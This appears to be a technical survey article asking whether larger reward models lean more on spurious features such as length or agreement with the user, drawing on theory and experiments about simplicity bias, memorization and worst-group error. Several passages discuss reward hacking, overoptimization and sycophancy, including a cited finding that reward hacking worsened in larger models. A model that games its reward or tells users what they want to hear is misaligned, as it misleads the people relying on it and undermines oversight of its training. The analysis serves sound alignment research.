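# Do larger models rely more or less on spurious features in reward data?

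## Spurious features in reward data, and what "more readily" can mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number rating how good the answer is. Chatbot developers train reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses these preferences, became widely known through ChatGPT. Language models now make many of the judgements too.

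A good answer and a bad one usually differ in several ways. If the answers that people pick are also mostly the longer ones, a network can lower its training error by scoring longer answers higher. Researchers disagree about whether larger networks do this more or less. A larger network can recognize quality more reliably, so relying on length should reduce its error less. But it can also pick up fainter patterns, memorize exceptions and learn the labellers' habits.

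### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

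The fitting step uses a formula from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater picks one answer over the other:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer that the rater chose, $y_r$ the one that the rater rejected, and $\succ$ means "wins against". The score $r_\theta(x,y)$ comes from the reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

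$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $D$. If the two answers get equal scores, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 50% and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the chosen answer is two points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss 0.13; two points behind, and the loss is 2.13. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The rater's reasons appear nowhere in the formula.

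Most reward models are language models with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A "larger reward model" is one built on a language model with more parameters.

In this setting the model that writes the answers goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$. The usual training objective for it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

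Its first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model that training started from. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An alternative, best-of-$n$ sampling, avoids the compute of training by leaving the policy unchanged. It draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

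Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In place of the reward model's score, it uses $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$, which is large for answers that training has made more likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that methods of this kind deteriorate under heavy optimization much as older methods with a separate reward model do, so evidence about them is also relevant to reward models.

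### Spurious features and mistaken labels

Much of the vocabulary comes from image classification. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used pictures of birds in which most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. The bird is the core feature, the property of the input that makes the label correct. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training pictures, but the classifier shouldn't rely on it.

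Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, make the same distinction in reward data. Core features are those that make an answer useful. Their standard examples of spurious features are length, formatting and agreement with the user, which merely correlate with raters' choices. These correlations arise because thorough answers tend to be long, careful writers use headings and lists, and on many topics the user is right, so a correct answer will agree with them.

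A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when that feature doesn't match the correct label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, stress that such rules do well on standard benchmarks, so they are easy to miss. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If most of the chosen answers in training agree with the user, a reward model that favors agreement can rank new pairs correctly as long as the better answers also agree, but its accuracy falls sharply when the better answer disagrees.

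Length is only partly a spurious feature, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that length and reward are linked partly because the extra words carry real information. A reward model that gave a full explanation and a one-line stub the same score would be a worse reward model.

With systematic label error, by contrast, the raters themselves make a predictable mistake, so a model that copies the mistake gets a lower training loss. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes raters who reward answers for accepting a false premise in the question, and a reward model that learns to score agreement highly.

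Moya and colleagues assume that human preferences stay the same when only the spurious features of an answer change and its core features do not. This assumption helps distinguish spurious features from systematic label errors. If raters see an answer again with empty sentences added and their preference doesn't change, length was a spurious feature of the data; if they now like the answer better, their labels are systematically wrong. Real data surely contain both, and the paper's own example of annotators who favour longer or more formal answers with equal content fits the assumption badly.

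The distinction matters for model size. With correct labels, a model that judged quality perfectly would also have the lowest possible loss, so getting better at the training task can also mean getting better at judging quality. But when the labels contain systematic errors, a model can lower its loss by learning to reproduce them, which makes its judgments of quality worse.

### A thousand pairs

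In a set of 1,000 correctly labelled answer pairs, the better answer might be the longer one in 800 pairs and the shorter one in the other 200. Sagawa and colleagues would call the 800 the majority group and the 200 the minority group. They use "worst-group error" for the error rate on whichever group a model handles worst. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models trained on votes from internet forums, splits its validation data the same way.

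We can compare a model that uses only length with two that use only quality, a small one that judges quality correctly 75% of the time and a larger one that does so 90% of the time.

| Rule | Correct among the 800 | Correct among the 200 | Overall accuracy | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 800 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Small model, quality only | 600 | 150 | 75% | 25% |
| Larger model, quality only | 720 | 180 | 90% | 10% |

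In this example, whose numbers are invented, the small model would gain five points of accuracy by switching to length, and the larger one would lose ten. Using a larger model would therefore fix the problem if training always found whichever rule scores best. But an overparameterized model, one large enough to fit every training example, can also use length and memorize the 200 exceptions. It would then score perfectly on the training pairs but get new pairs of the minority kind wrong.

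Training can also combine the cues. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on probabilities, not just on which answer scores higher, so a weighted sum of the cues gives the lowest loss. If the model's mistakes about quality are equally common in both groups, the ideal weight for each cue is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. Length is right 800 times and wrong 200 times, so its odds are 4 to 1 and its weight is about 1.39. The weight for quality is about 1.10 in the small model (odds of 3 to 1) and 2.20 in the larger one (9 to 1).

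So the weight on length is the same in both models, but when length and quality conflict, the small model's ranking follows length and the larger model's follows quality. Adding length doesn't correct any of the larger model's rankings. It does make the model more confident where the cues agree and less confident where they conflict, which lowers the average loss from about 0.33 to about 0.25. Training therefore favors using length even in a model that judges quality well.

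Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for simple models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. If chosen answers are longer on average, or if length correlates with the core features, the best-fitting weights will generally include some weight on length. Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove that weight, because it comes from the make-up of the data. The proof holds where score gaps are small. It also takes the features as given, so it doesn't cover what happens when a larger network has better features, which is most of what people want to know about size.

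### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether larger models pick up spurious features more readily could mean any of these:

1. How much weight does a trained reward model put on the feature?
2. How soon does the reward model fail when something optimizes against it?
3. Does a larger policy exploit a fixed flaw more than a smaller policy does?
4. Does a larger model copy errors in the labels more faithfully?

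Even for the question about weight, the effect of model size depends on the measure. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, average the squared gap between the scores of paired answers that differ only in spurious features. By that measure, the two models that combine both cues in the 1,000-pair example rely on length equally. Wang and colleagues instead correlate the model's pick with the longer answer. This correlation is 1 for the small model, which always picks the longer answer, and 0.48 for the larger one.

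Failure under optimization depends on more than the weight a reward model gives to spurious features. In experiments on this failure, the proxy reward is the learned score that the policy is trained to raise, and the gold reward is a score that the experimenters treat as the truth. Overoptimization occurs when raising the proxy further lowers the gold reward. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the policy really does get better at the proxy, but the proxy doesn't quite match the goal. Rafailov and colleagues list two common explanations. The reward model may have learned spurious correlations, or the policy may have started producing kinds of answers that were absent from the reward model's training data, where its scores mean little. A reward model could be nearly free of length bias and still fail for the second reason.

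The reverse can happen too. In the example, length never overturns a ranking in the larger model. But if best-of-n sampling draws sixteen answers, and the model scores several of them equally apart from length, the longest of those always ranks first among them. A weight on length that causes no errors on test pairs can therefore still push a policy towards padding.

Comparing policies of different sizes requires holding the reward fixed. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that its designers did not intend, and a more capable policy would presumably find more such ways. However, Lambert lists larger policies among the remedies for overoptimization, because they can increase the reward while moving a smaller KL distance from where they started. Results from DPO can't settle this, because in DPO the policy also defines the reward, so using a larger network changes both.

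To include label errors in the example, suppose the raters are misled by length in 100 of the 200 minority pairs and mark the longer, worse answer as the better one. A model with perfect judgement of quality now agrees with the labels 900 times out of 1,000, and so does a model that judges only by length. If the raters' mistakes follow a pattern, such as happening mostly on technical topics, a model that has learned both quality and the pattern can agree with the labels more often than either, up to all 1,000 times. In this version, greater ability lowers the loss by making the model better at predicting the raters' mistakes.

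The four answers need not match, and there is some evidence that closely related ones don't. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether training a model on labels it had generated itself would weaken its existing flaws. In language models with 70 billion parameters, the method suppressed spurious correlations more than it had in smaller ones. But it reduced reward hacking in none of the runs at that size, compared with 58% in smaller models, and on average reward hacking got worse. The study had about ten runs for each flaw and didn't test reward models, so it is weak evidence for any general rule about model size. It is enough to show that "larger models do better on spurious features" doesn't carry over to reward hacking.

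### Size and what comes with it

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that handle both images and text, and found that the larger ones were sycophantic less often, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy rate. The paper suggests that larger models may be better at weighing visual evidence, or that they may have seen more varied training data, with more examples that reward honest criticism. Comparing finished models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

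Differences in model generation also make it harder to isolate the effect of size. Lambert describes how developers routinely train smaller models on the outputs of stronger ones, so a small model from this year may have learned much of its behaviour, good and bad, from a large one. If it relies on length less than a much larger model from three years ago, that is almost no evidence about the effect of parameter count.

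Wang and colleagues come closer to a clean test. They trained models from a single family, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same 15 million comparisons with the same learning rate and batch size. Compute still rises with size, because a larger model does more arithmetic on each example. Holding compute equal would require training the larger models on fewer comparisons, so the data would differ.

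## How extra capacity changes which feature a network uses

A larger network could fit the last section's 1,000 answer pairs by judging quality better, or by ranking on length and memorizing the 200 exceptions. Once it has memorized them, nothing in the training loss pushes it towards judging quality. Researchers have evidence for both effects, but most of it comes from image classifiers and toy datasets, and neither effect applies to reward models without some adjustment.

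### Simple features come first

Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, tends to find simple rules before complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and several have credited it with making networks work on new data at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to show how it can cause harm. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because all the positive examples lie on one side of a threshold. In a "5-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

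When both kinds of feature predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks used only the linear one. The researchers tested this by shuffling a feature across examples so that it no longer carried any information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature lowered accuracy to chance, while shuffling every slab feature left accuracy unchanged, even in a dataset with 249 slab features and a single linear one. The networks were able to learn the slab features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the linear feature was removed.

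In a further experiment, the researchers added noise to the simple, linear feature so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the 7-slab features each allowed 100%. Networks with one or two hidden layers, 100 to 300 units wide, all relied on the noisy feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Tripling the width made almost no difference. The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, which is more than the noisy feature allows, so they presumably memorized most of the examples that feature gets wrong. These are tiny networks on artificial data, but they show that having room to represent a better rule isn't enough for training to find it.

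Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that determine which feature a network uses: predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In their artificial datasets, they made a shortcut more available by multiplying it by a scaling factor, then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. Even the optimal classifier gives the shortcut some weight because it correlates with the label, so they counted only reliance beyond that level as bias. Networks often relied more on a highly available shortcut than on a more predictive core feature.

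After one gradient step on the 1,000 pairs, a cue with a larger scale can outweigh a more reliable one. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two cues, each equal to $+a$ for the answer it favors and $-a$ for the other, and both weights start at zero. After the step, a cue's contribution to the score is proportional to $a^2(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs on which the cue is right. If $a = 1$ for both cues, this expression equals 0.6 for length ($p = 0.8$) and 0.8 for the larger model's judgement of quality ($p = 0.9$). Doubling the scale of length raises its value to 2.4, three times that of quality.

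A linear model recovers from this start if it is trained for long enough, and Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to introduce the bias, and deeper networks were more biased. Hermann and colleagues also prove that, in an approximation to a very wide two-layer network, the more available of two equally predictive features always has more influence. So adding layers, a common way to make a network bigger, increased reliance on shortcuts in these experiments. The experiments don't show whether this holds for pretrained language models, but length and formatting must be far more available to a language model than truth is.

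Later theoretical work looks more closely at the order in which networks learn features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. It proves that training picks up an easier spurious feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a model in which the part of the output that comes from a strong, frequent spurious feature settles much sooner than the part from the core feature.

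### When a larger network can read the core feature

Shah and Hermann mostly trained networks from scratch, using features that any of the networks could have learned. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and a large language model may already represent whether a proof is valid while a small one doesn't. Size would then change which features are available during reward training.

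Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give the best support for this idea. They begin with a network of limited width that has to learn a mixture of tasks. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and its $j$-th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$. The network with the lowest loss keeps the features with the highest utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

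and has room for only as many features as it is wide. A feature of strength 1 has a utility of 0.5 if its task makes up half the data and 0.0025 if its task makes up 0.25%. A narrow network never learns the rare feature however long it trains, because more useful ones fill all the space.

The cause is interference between tasks during training. A narrow network makes a little progress on each example of the rare task, but updates from common tasks overwrite that progress before the next rare example arrives. A wide network already fits the common tasks well, so their updates are weak and progress on the rare task accumulates.

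Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed two invented tasks into the text, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they got both the training examples and new ones right. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction the invented task used (cosine similarity 0.10 ± 0.09). In the billion-parameter model, the similarity was practically zero.

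This makes it quite plausible that a larger reward model represents quality better, but it doesn't follow that the model relies less on length. A shortcut substitutes for another feature, which can't happen in the theory because its tasks use separate features and have separate labels. Once length predicts the preferred answer on most pairs, the loss on those pairs falls, and training pushes the model less to learn anything else from them. Extra width also adds features without removing any, and length would have high utility at every size.

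In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) study when a complex feature becomes worth learning. In their theory, a learner minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe its rule and to correct the rule's mistakes on the data. The theory predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the amount of data grows, and networks followed this path on a partly synthetic benchmark.

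In an example with invented numbers, a length rule that is right on 80% of pairs needs about 0.72 bits of correction per pair, and a quality rule that is right on 90% needs 0.47. If the quality rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it needs fewer bits in total after about 40,000 pairs. Pretraining may reduce the extra bits, though this goes beyond the theory, because a model that already represents quality only has to connect that representation to its score. If that took 1,000 bits, the switch would come at about 4,000 pairs, and a larger model would stop relying on length after less data.

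### Overparameterization as a hidden penalty

Regression is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of adding parameters that don't bring better features. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) replace an example's core feature with an unrelated one, such as swapping a boat for a truck while keeping the blue background. They measure spurious reliance by how strongly the model's output still correlates with the original label.

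For ordinary linear regression with enough data, the expected answer is zero. The label depends only on the core feature, and least squares finds that out. Reliance appears when training includes a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Two moderate weights on correlated features have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the penalty spreads weight onto the spurious feature. In the simplest case, with plentiful data and one feature of each kind, both of variance 1 and with correlation $\alpha$ between them, the spurious weight is

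$$w_{\text{spu}} = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2}.$$

When the core and spurious features have a correlation of 0.8, the weight on the spurious feature is zero without a penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is 0.14, and the weight on the core feature is 0.81. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where a larger penalty still increases spurious reliance. Developers who tune a model on data that resembles the training set will therefore tend to introduce some reliance on the spurious feature.

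They then turn to a model that feeds the input through $p$ fixed random nonlinear units and trains only the last layer. When $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, this model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of each feature, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the units. The first term in the brackets stays positive even if the developer sets $\lambda$ to zero. An overparameterized model of this kind therefore relies on the spurious feature in cases where plain linear regression wouldn't.

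The first term doesn't contain $p$, so once the model is far larger than its dataset, doubling its size again leaves that term unchanged and shrinks the other one. In this theory, the harm comes from being overparameterized at all rather than from further growth, and more data reduces it. The random units never get better at detecting the core feature, so the result isn't evidence against the possibility that better features help.

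### Memorizing the exceptions

The case that growth itself makes matters worse rests mainly on Sagawa and colleagues, and it depends on how they trained. They minimized a reweighted loss,

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(w) = \hat{\mathbb E}\left[\frac{1}{\hat p_g}\,\ell\big(w;(x,y)\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on an example and $\hat p_g$ is the share of the training data that belongs to its group. The groups are the combinations of label and spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land. An example from a group that makes up 1% of the data counts a hundred times as much as it would if its group were all of the data, so every group has equal influence on the total. A model that can't fit everything then has good reason to find a rule that works for all the groups.

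The researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from other hair. Most of the blond people in it are women, so gender is a spurious feature and blond men are the smallest group. For CelebA, they varied the width of an image network from 1 to 96. For the birds, they took features from a fixed, pretrained network, passed them through 1 to 10,000 random projections, and trained only a final layer.

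| Training method and model size | Worst-group test error, CelebA | Worst-group test error, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted, large models | above 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary loss, all sizes | above 50% | about 44% |

The best small models also made many mistakes in training, with worst-group training errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on the bird images. The large models made no training mistakes, but on new images they did worst on the smallest groups. Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone looking only at the average would have concluded that the extra capacity helped.

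People who cite this result tend to overlook the third row, where the worst group did badly at every model size with the ordinary loss. Extra capacity hurt the worst group only by removing the benefit of reweighting. The third row is the relevant one for reward models because their standard loss counts every comparison equally. Even for that case the evidence isn't settled, since Pham and colleagues later got contrary results with larger image and text classifiers.

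### Counting the points to memorize

To find out why large models failed, Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with 3,000 points. Each point has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either $+1$ or $-1$, which match in 90% of cases. The model sees neither directly. It sees 100 noisy readings of each:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal N(y\mathbf 1,\ 100\, I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal N(a\mathbf 1,\ I).$$

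Each core reading is the label plus noise of variance 100, and each spurious reading is the attribute plus noise of variance 1. With the reweighted loss, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models' error levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious readings with pure noise, a large model did best.

Their explanation is that many different models fit all 3,000 points, and training tends towards those that memorize as few points as possible. A rough calculation shows why this favours the spurious feature. The average of the 100 core readings is centred on the label with variance $100/100 = 1$, so it has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-1) \approx 15.9\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that used only the core readings would therefore get about 476 of the 3,000 points wrong and have to memorize them.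 The average of the spurious readings has a variance of just 0.01, so it reveals the attribute almost perfectly. A model that used only the spurious readings would have to memorize just the 300 points where attribute and label differ.

| Version of the data | Points left by the spurious rule | Points left by the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 points, 90% majority, core variance 100 | 300 | 476 |
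| 3,000 points, 50% majority, core variance 100 | 1,500 | 476 |
| 3,000 points, 90% majority, core variance 25 | 300 | 68 |
| 600 points, 50% majority, core variance 100 | 300 | 95 |

The core rule is much easier to fit when the dataset is balanced, and the two rules are equally easy to fit when the majority group makes up about 84% of the data. Consistent with this, large models in the simulations had lower worst-group error than all the small ones when the groups were equal in size. Making the spurious readings noisier had a similar effect, and small models did better only when the spurious readings were at least as informative as the core ones.

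The row with a core variance of 25 isn't from the paper. It shows what happens if a model extracts the core feature with half the noise, as a larger pretrained network might. The core rule then leaves only 68 points. Any core variance below about 61 would favor the core rule. Greater size can therefore help a network extract the core feature, which favors the core rule, and also make memorization easier, which favors the spurious rule. The net effect depends on how much each improves with size. The synthetic and bird experiments couldn't show this trade-off, because random projections add capacity to memorize without extracting anything new from the input.

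The arithmetic is only an illustration, because it compares two pure rules and real training can blend them. A model that used only the spurious readings would get nearly every minority point wrong on new data, so the large models, with an error of 55%, were using a mix of the two rules.

Sagawa and colleagues make the argument exact in a simpler linear model. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ features of pure noise. If $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The model can then correct its score on one training point by adding weight along that point's noise vector, without changing the other scores much. Memorizing a point this way, by shifting its score by $c$, adds about $c^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared size of the weights, where $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the squared length of the noise vector.

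That price matters because logistic regression without a penalty, when it can fit every point, converges in direction to the solution with the smallest weights. For positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, some solution that ignores the core feature satisfies

$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

while every solution that ignores the spurious feature satisfies

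$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

The weight norm needed to fit the training data with the shortcut grows with the number of minority points $n_{\text{min}}$, while the norm needed with the core rule grows with the size of the whole dataset $n$. If the minority is small enough, the model uses the shortcut. The theorem shows that worst-group error is then at least two thirds for large $N$, compared with less than a quarter for a model without noise features. The theorem assumes an extreme imbalance of at least 2,000 majority points for each minority point, so it proves that the effect can happen but gives little idea of how often it does.

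The same analysis explains why upweighting the minority fails in large models. Once a model fits every point, multiplying the loss on some of them by a hundred no longer changes which solution training approaches. Removing majority points does change the solution, because a model that uses the core rule then has fewer points to memorize. In the last row of the table, where every group is cut to the size of the smallest, a model using the core rule has to memorize 95 points, while one using the spurious rule still has to memorize 300.

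On CelebA, cutting the groups to equal size left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. With balanced data, increasing network size reduced both errors.

A strong penalty on the weights also restored much of the benefit of reweighting by keeping large models from fitting every training point, but it raised their average error. So the failure depends on fitting the training data perfectly, and it's far from clear that reward models ever do.

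### Memorization grows with language models

Larger networks can memorize more. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained networks of many sizes on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. Random bits have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The amount stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about half a bit to one bit per parameter.

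Larger networks also needed fewer repetitions to memorize a sequence. After training on one set of sequences, networks learned a new set faster, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new sequences after a single presentation.

Real language models also memorize more as they get larger. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, prompted 20 models from six families with 32 tokens of their own training text and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. Within a family, the share of passages recalled rose with model size, almost in a straight line on logarithmic scales. Between families, it differed by up to a factor of 100, mostly because of the training data, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much a model has memorized.

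Larger models in a family also recalled rarer text, and usually a greater share of what they recalled was ordinary prose rather than code or other rigid formats. In the Pythia models, prose rose from 5.5% of memorized passages at one billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that total memorization levels off near a model's capacity, so a larger dataset leaves less capacity to memorize each example. With enough data, the model replaces details of single examples with general knowledge.

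For preference data, though, capacity is hardly a constraint, because the label on each comparison is only one bit. The smallest model that Wang and colleagues trained has 1.5 billion parameters and could store around a billion bits by Nguyen's estimate, while its training data contained 15 million labels. A reward model needs some of that capacity to tell the pairs apart, and pretraining has already filled much of it, but a lot is still left. If small reward models don't memorize their exceptions, lack of capacity is probably not the reason.

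Memorizing exceptions can also be useful. Huang and colleagues argue that larger models learn the rule behind rare examples by retaining them. In their experiments, they withheld a rare task for long stretches and then supplied it in bursts. Small networks lost the signal between bursts, while large ones kept it and built on it. Similarly, a reward model that remembers a few hundred cases where the short answer won might learn what those answers have in common. The memorization argument depends on the model storing each case separately and learning nothing from them as a group.

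### Whether reward models memorize their exceptions

Common training practice gives larger reward models little chance to benefit from their extra capacity. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes a reward model with 6 billion parameters that was trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data. The model was quite sensitive to the number of epochs and quickly overfitted when trained for more than one.

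When training makes a single pass over the data, the model sees each comparison before it can memorize the label. Its loss on that comparison is in effect a test on new data, and a model that ranks by length incurs a higher loss each time the shorter answer wins. Memorizing the pair afterwards doesn't reduce later losses, because the pair doesn't appear again. These exceptions therefore continue to train the model away from ranking by length until training ends, whatever the model's size. This argument is somewhat weaker for real datasets, which often contain several comparisons for the same prompt or near-duplicates of the same answer.

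*Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, describes reward models that suffered from "high memorisation" and collapsed on a second pass through the same data. Cohere avoided this by using about 4 million lower-quality comparisons in one stage and 350,000 better ones in another.

Training for more than one epoch doesn't always do much harm. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in preference training, usually stopped after one or two epochs but found that accuracy on held-out pairs hadn't fallen much after five. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that one epoch is common practice and that several recent projects got strong results with two or more. Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch.

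Disagreement among raters also makes a perfect fit harder. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two labellers comparing summaries agreed on 66.9% of pairs in one validation set. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, each labeller picks the less well-supported summary about 21% of the time. At that rate, the study's largest training set, with 64,000 comparisons, would contain over 13,000 labels that no rule about quality could predict.

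This kind of noise would also shrink the spurious rule's advantage. If 21% of the labels in Sagawa's synthetic dataset were flipped at random, the network would have to memorize about 800 points with the spurious rule and about 900 with the core rule. Those counts are much closer than the 300 and 476 without the flipped labels.

Some indirect evidence suggests that reward models don't fit such labels closely. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of the data, and accuracy barely changed until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. The pattern was similar at each model size tested. If larger models were storing wrong labels at the expense of general rules, their accuracy would probably have dropped more.

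In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half of the training labels arbitrary lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 84.3% to 75.7%, even after five epochs. But random errors are the easy case, because they don't correlate with length or any other feature. Neither experiment measured accuracy on the pairs where a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The clearest exception is a reward model in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). When it was trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences, its loss rapidly fell to zero and it learned surface patterns. Replacing the all-or-nothing labels with softer probabilities kept the loss above zero and improved performance considerably. The zero loss is the perfect fit that Sagawa's argument requires. But pairs with a very clear winner probably include few exceptions to memorize,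 and simplicity bias would explain the result just as well.

So the memorization argument looks weak for a reward model that sees noisy data once, and stronger for one that makes several passes over a small, clean set. Simplicity bias doesn't go away with a single pass, and may even get worse, because training stops after the model has learned the simple features but before it has learned the more complex ones as well. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyzes an extreme case, in which a reward model that starts with equal scores for all answers takes a single gradient step. The gap between two answers' scores is then proportional to the difference in their wins minus losses, so the score of an answer that appears in few comparisons hardly moves. This protects the model from flukes, but it also means that a rare kind of exception has little influence.

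Size could help here if larger models pick up the core feature sooner. Huang and colleagues found that their larger language models picked up the features of the invented tasks earlier in training. A reward model that did the same would have more of its single pass left for learning to use those features. In the summarization study, doubling the size of the reward models raised validation accuracy by about 1.8%, compared with 1.1% for doubling the data. But we can't tell from average accuracy which feature the gain came from, as the results with the CelebA networks showed. A direct test would be to train reward models of several sizes on the same comparisons, for one epoch and for five, and report accuracy separately on the pairs where the shorter answer is better.

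## Image and text classifiers as they grew

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and text classifiers of many sizes and measured their errors on the worst group, meaning the group they classified least accurately. Larger networks did no worse on that group, and on half of the tasks larger pretrained networks did better.

### Four tasks and several families of network

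In each task, a spurious feature points to the wrong label on a small group of training examples.

| Task | Spurious feature | Rarest group in training | Worst-group error as pretrained networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | Background | 56 of 4,795 (1.2%) | Fell |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%) | Flat |
| CelebA: lipstick or not | Earrings | 4,516 of 162,770 (2.8%) | Flat |
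| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 1,483 of 205,357 (0.7%) | Fell |

In MultiNLI, the network must classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" appear far more often in contradictions than in sentences that follow, so a network can use them as a shortcut.

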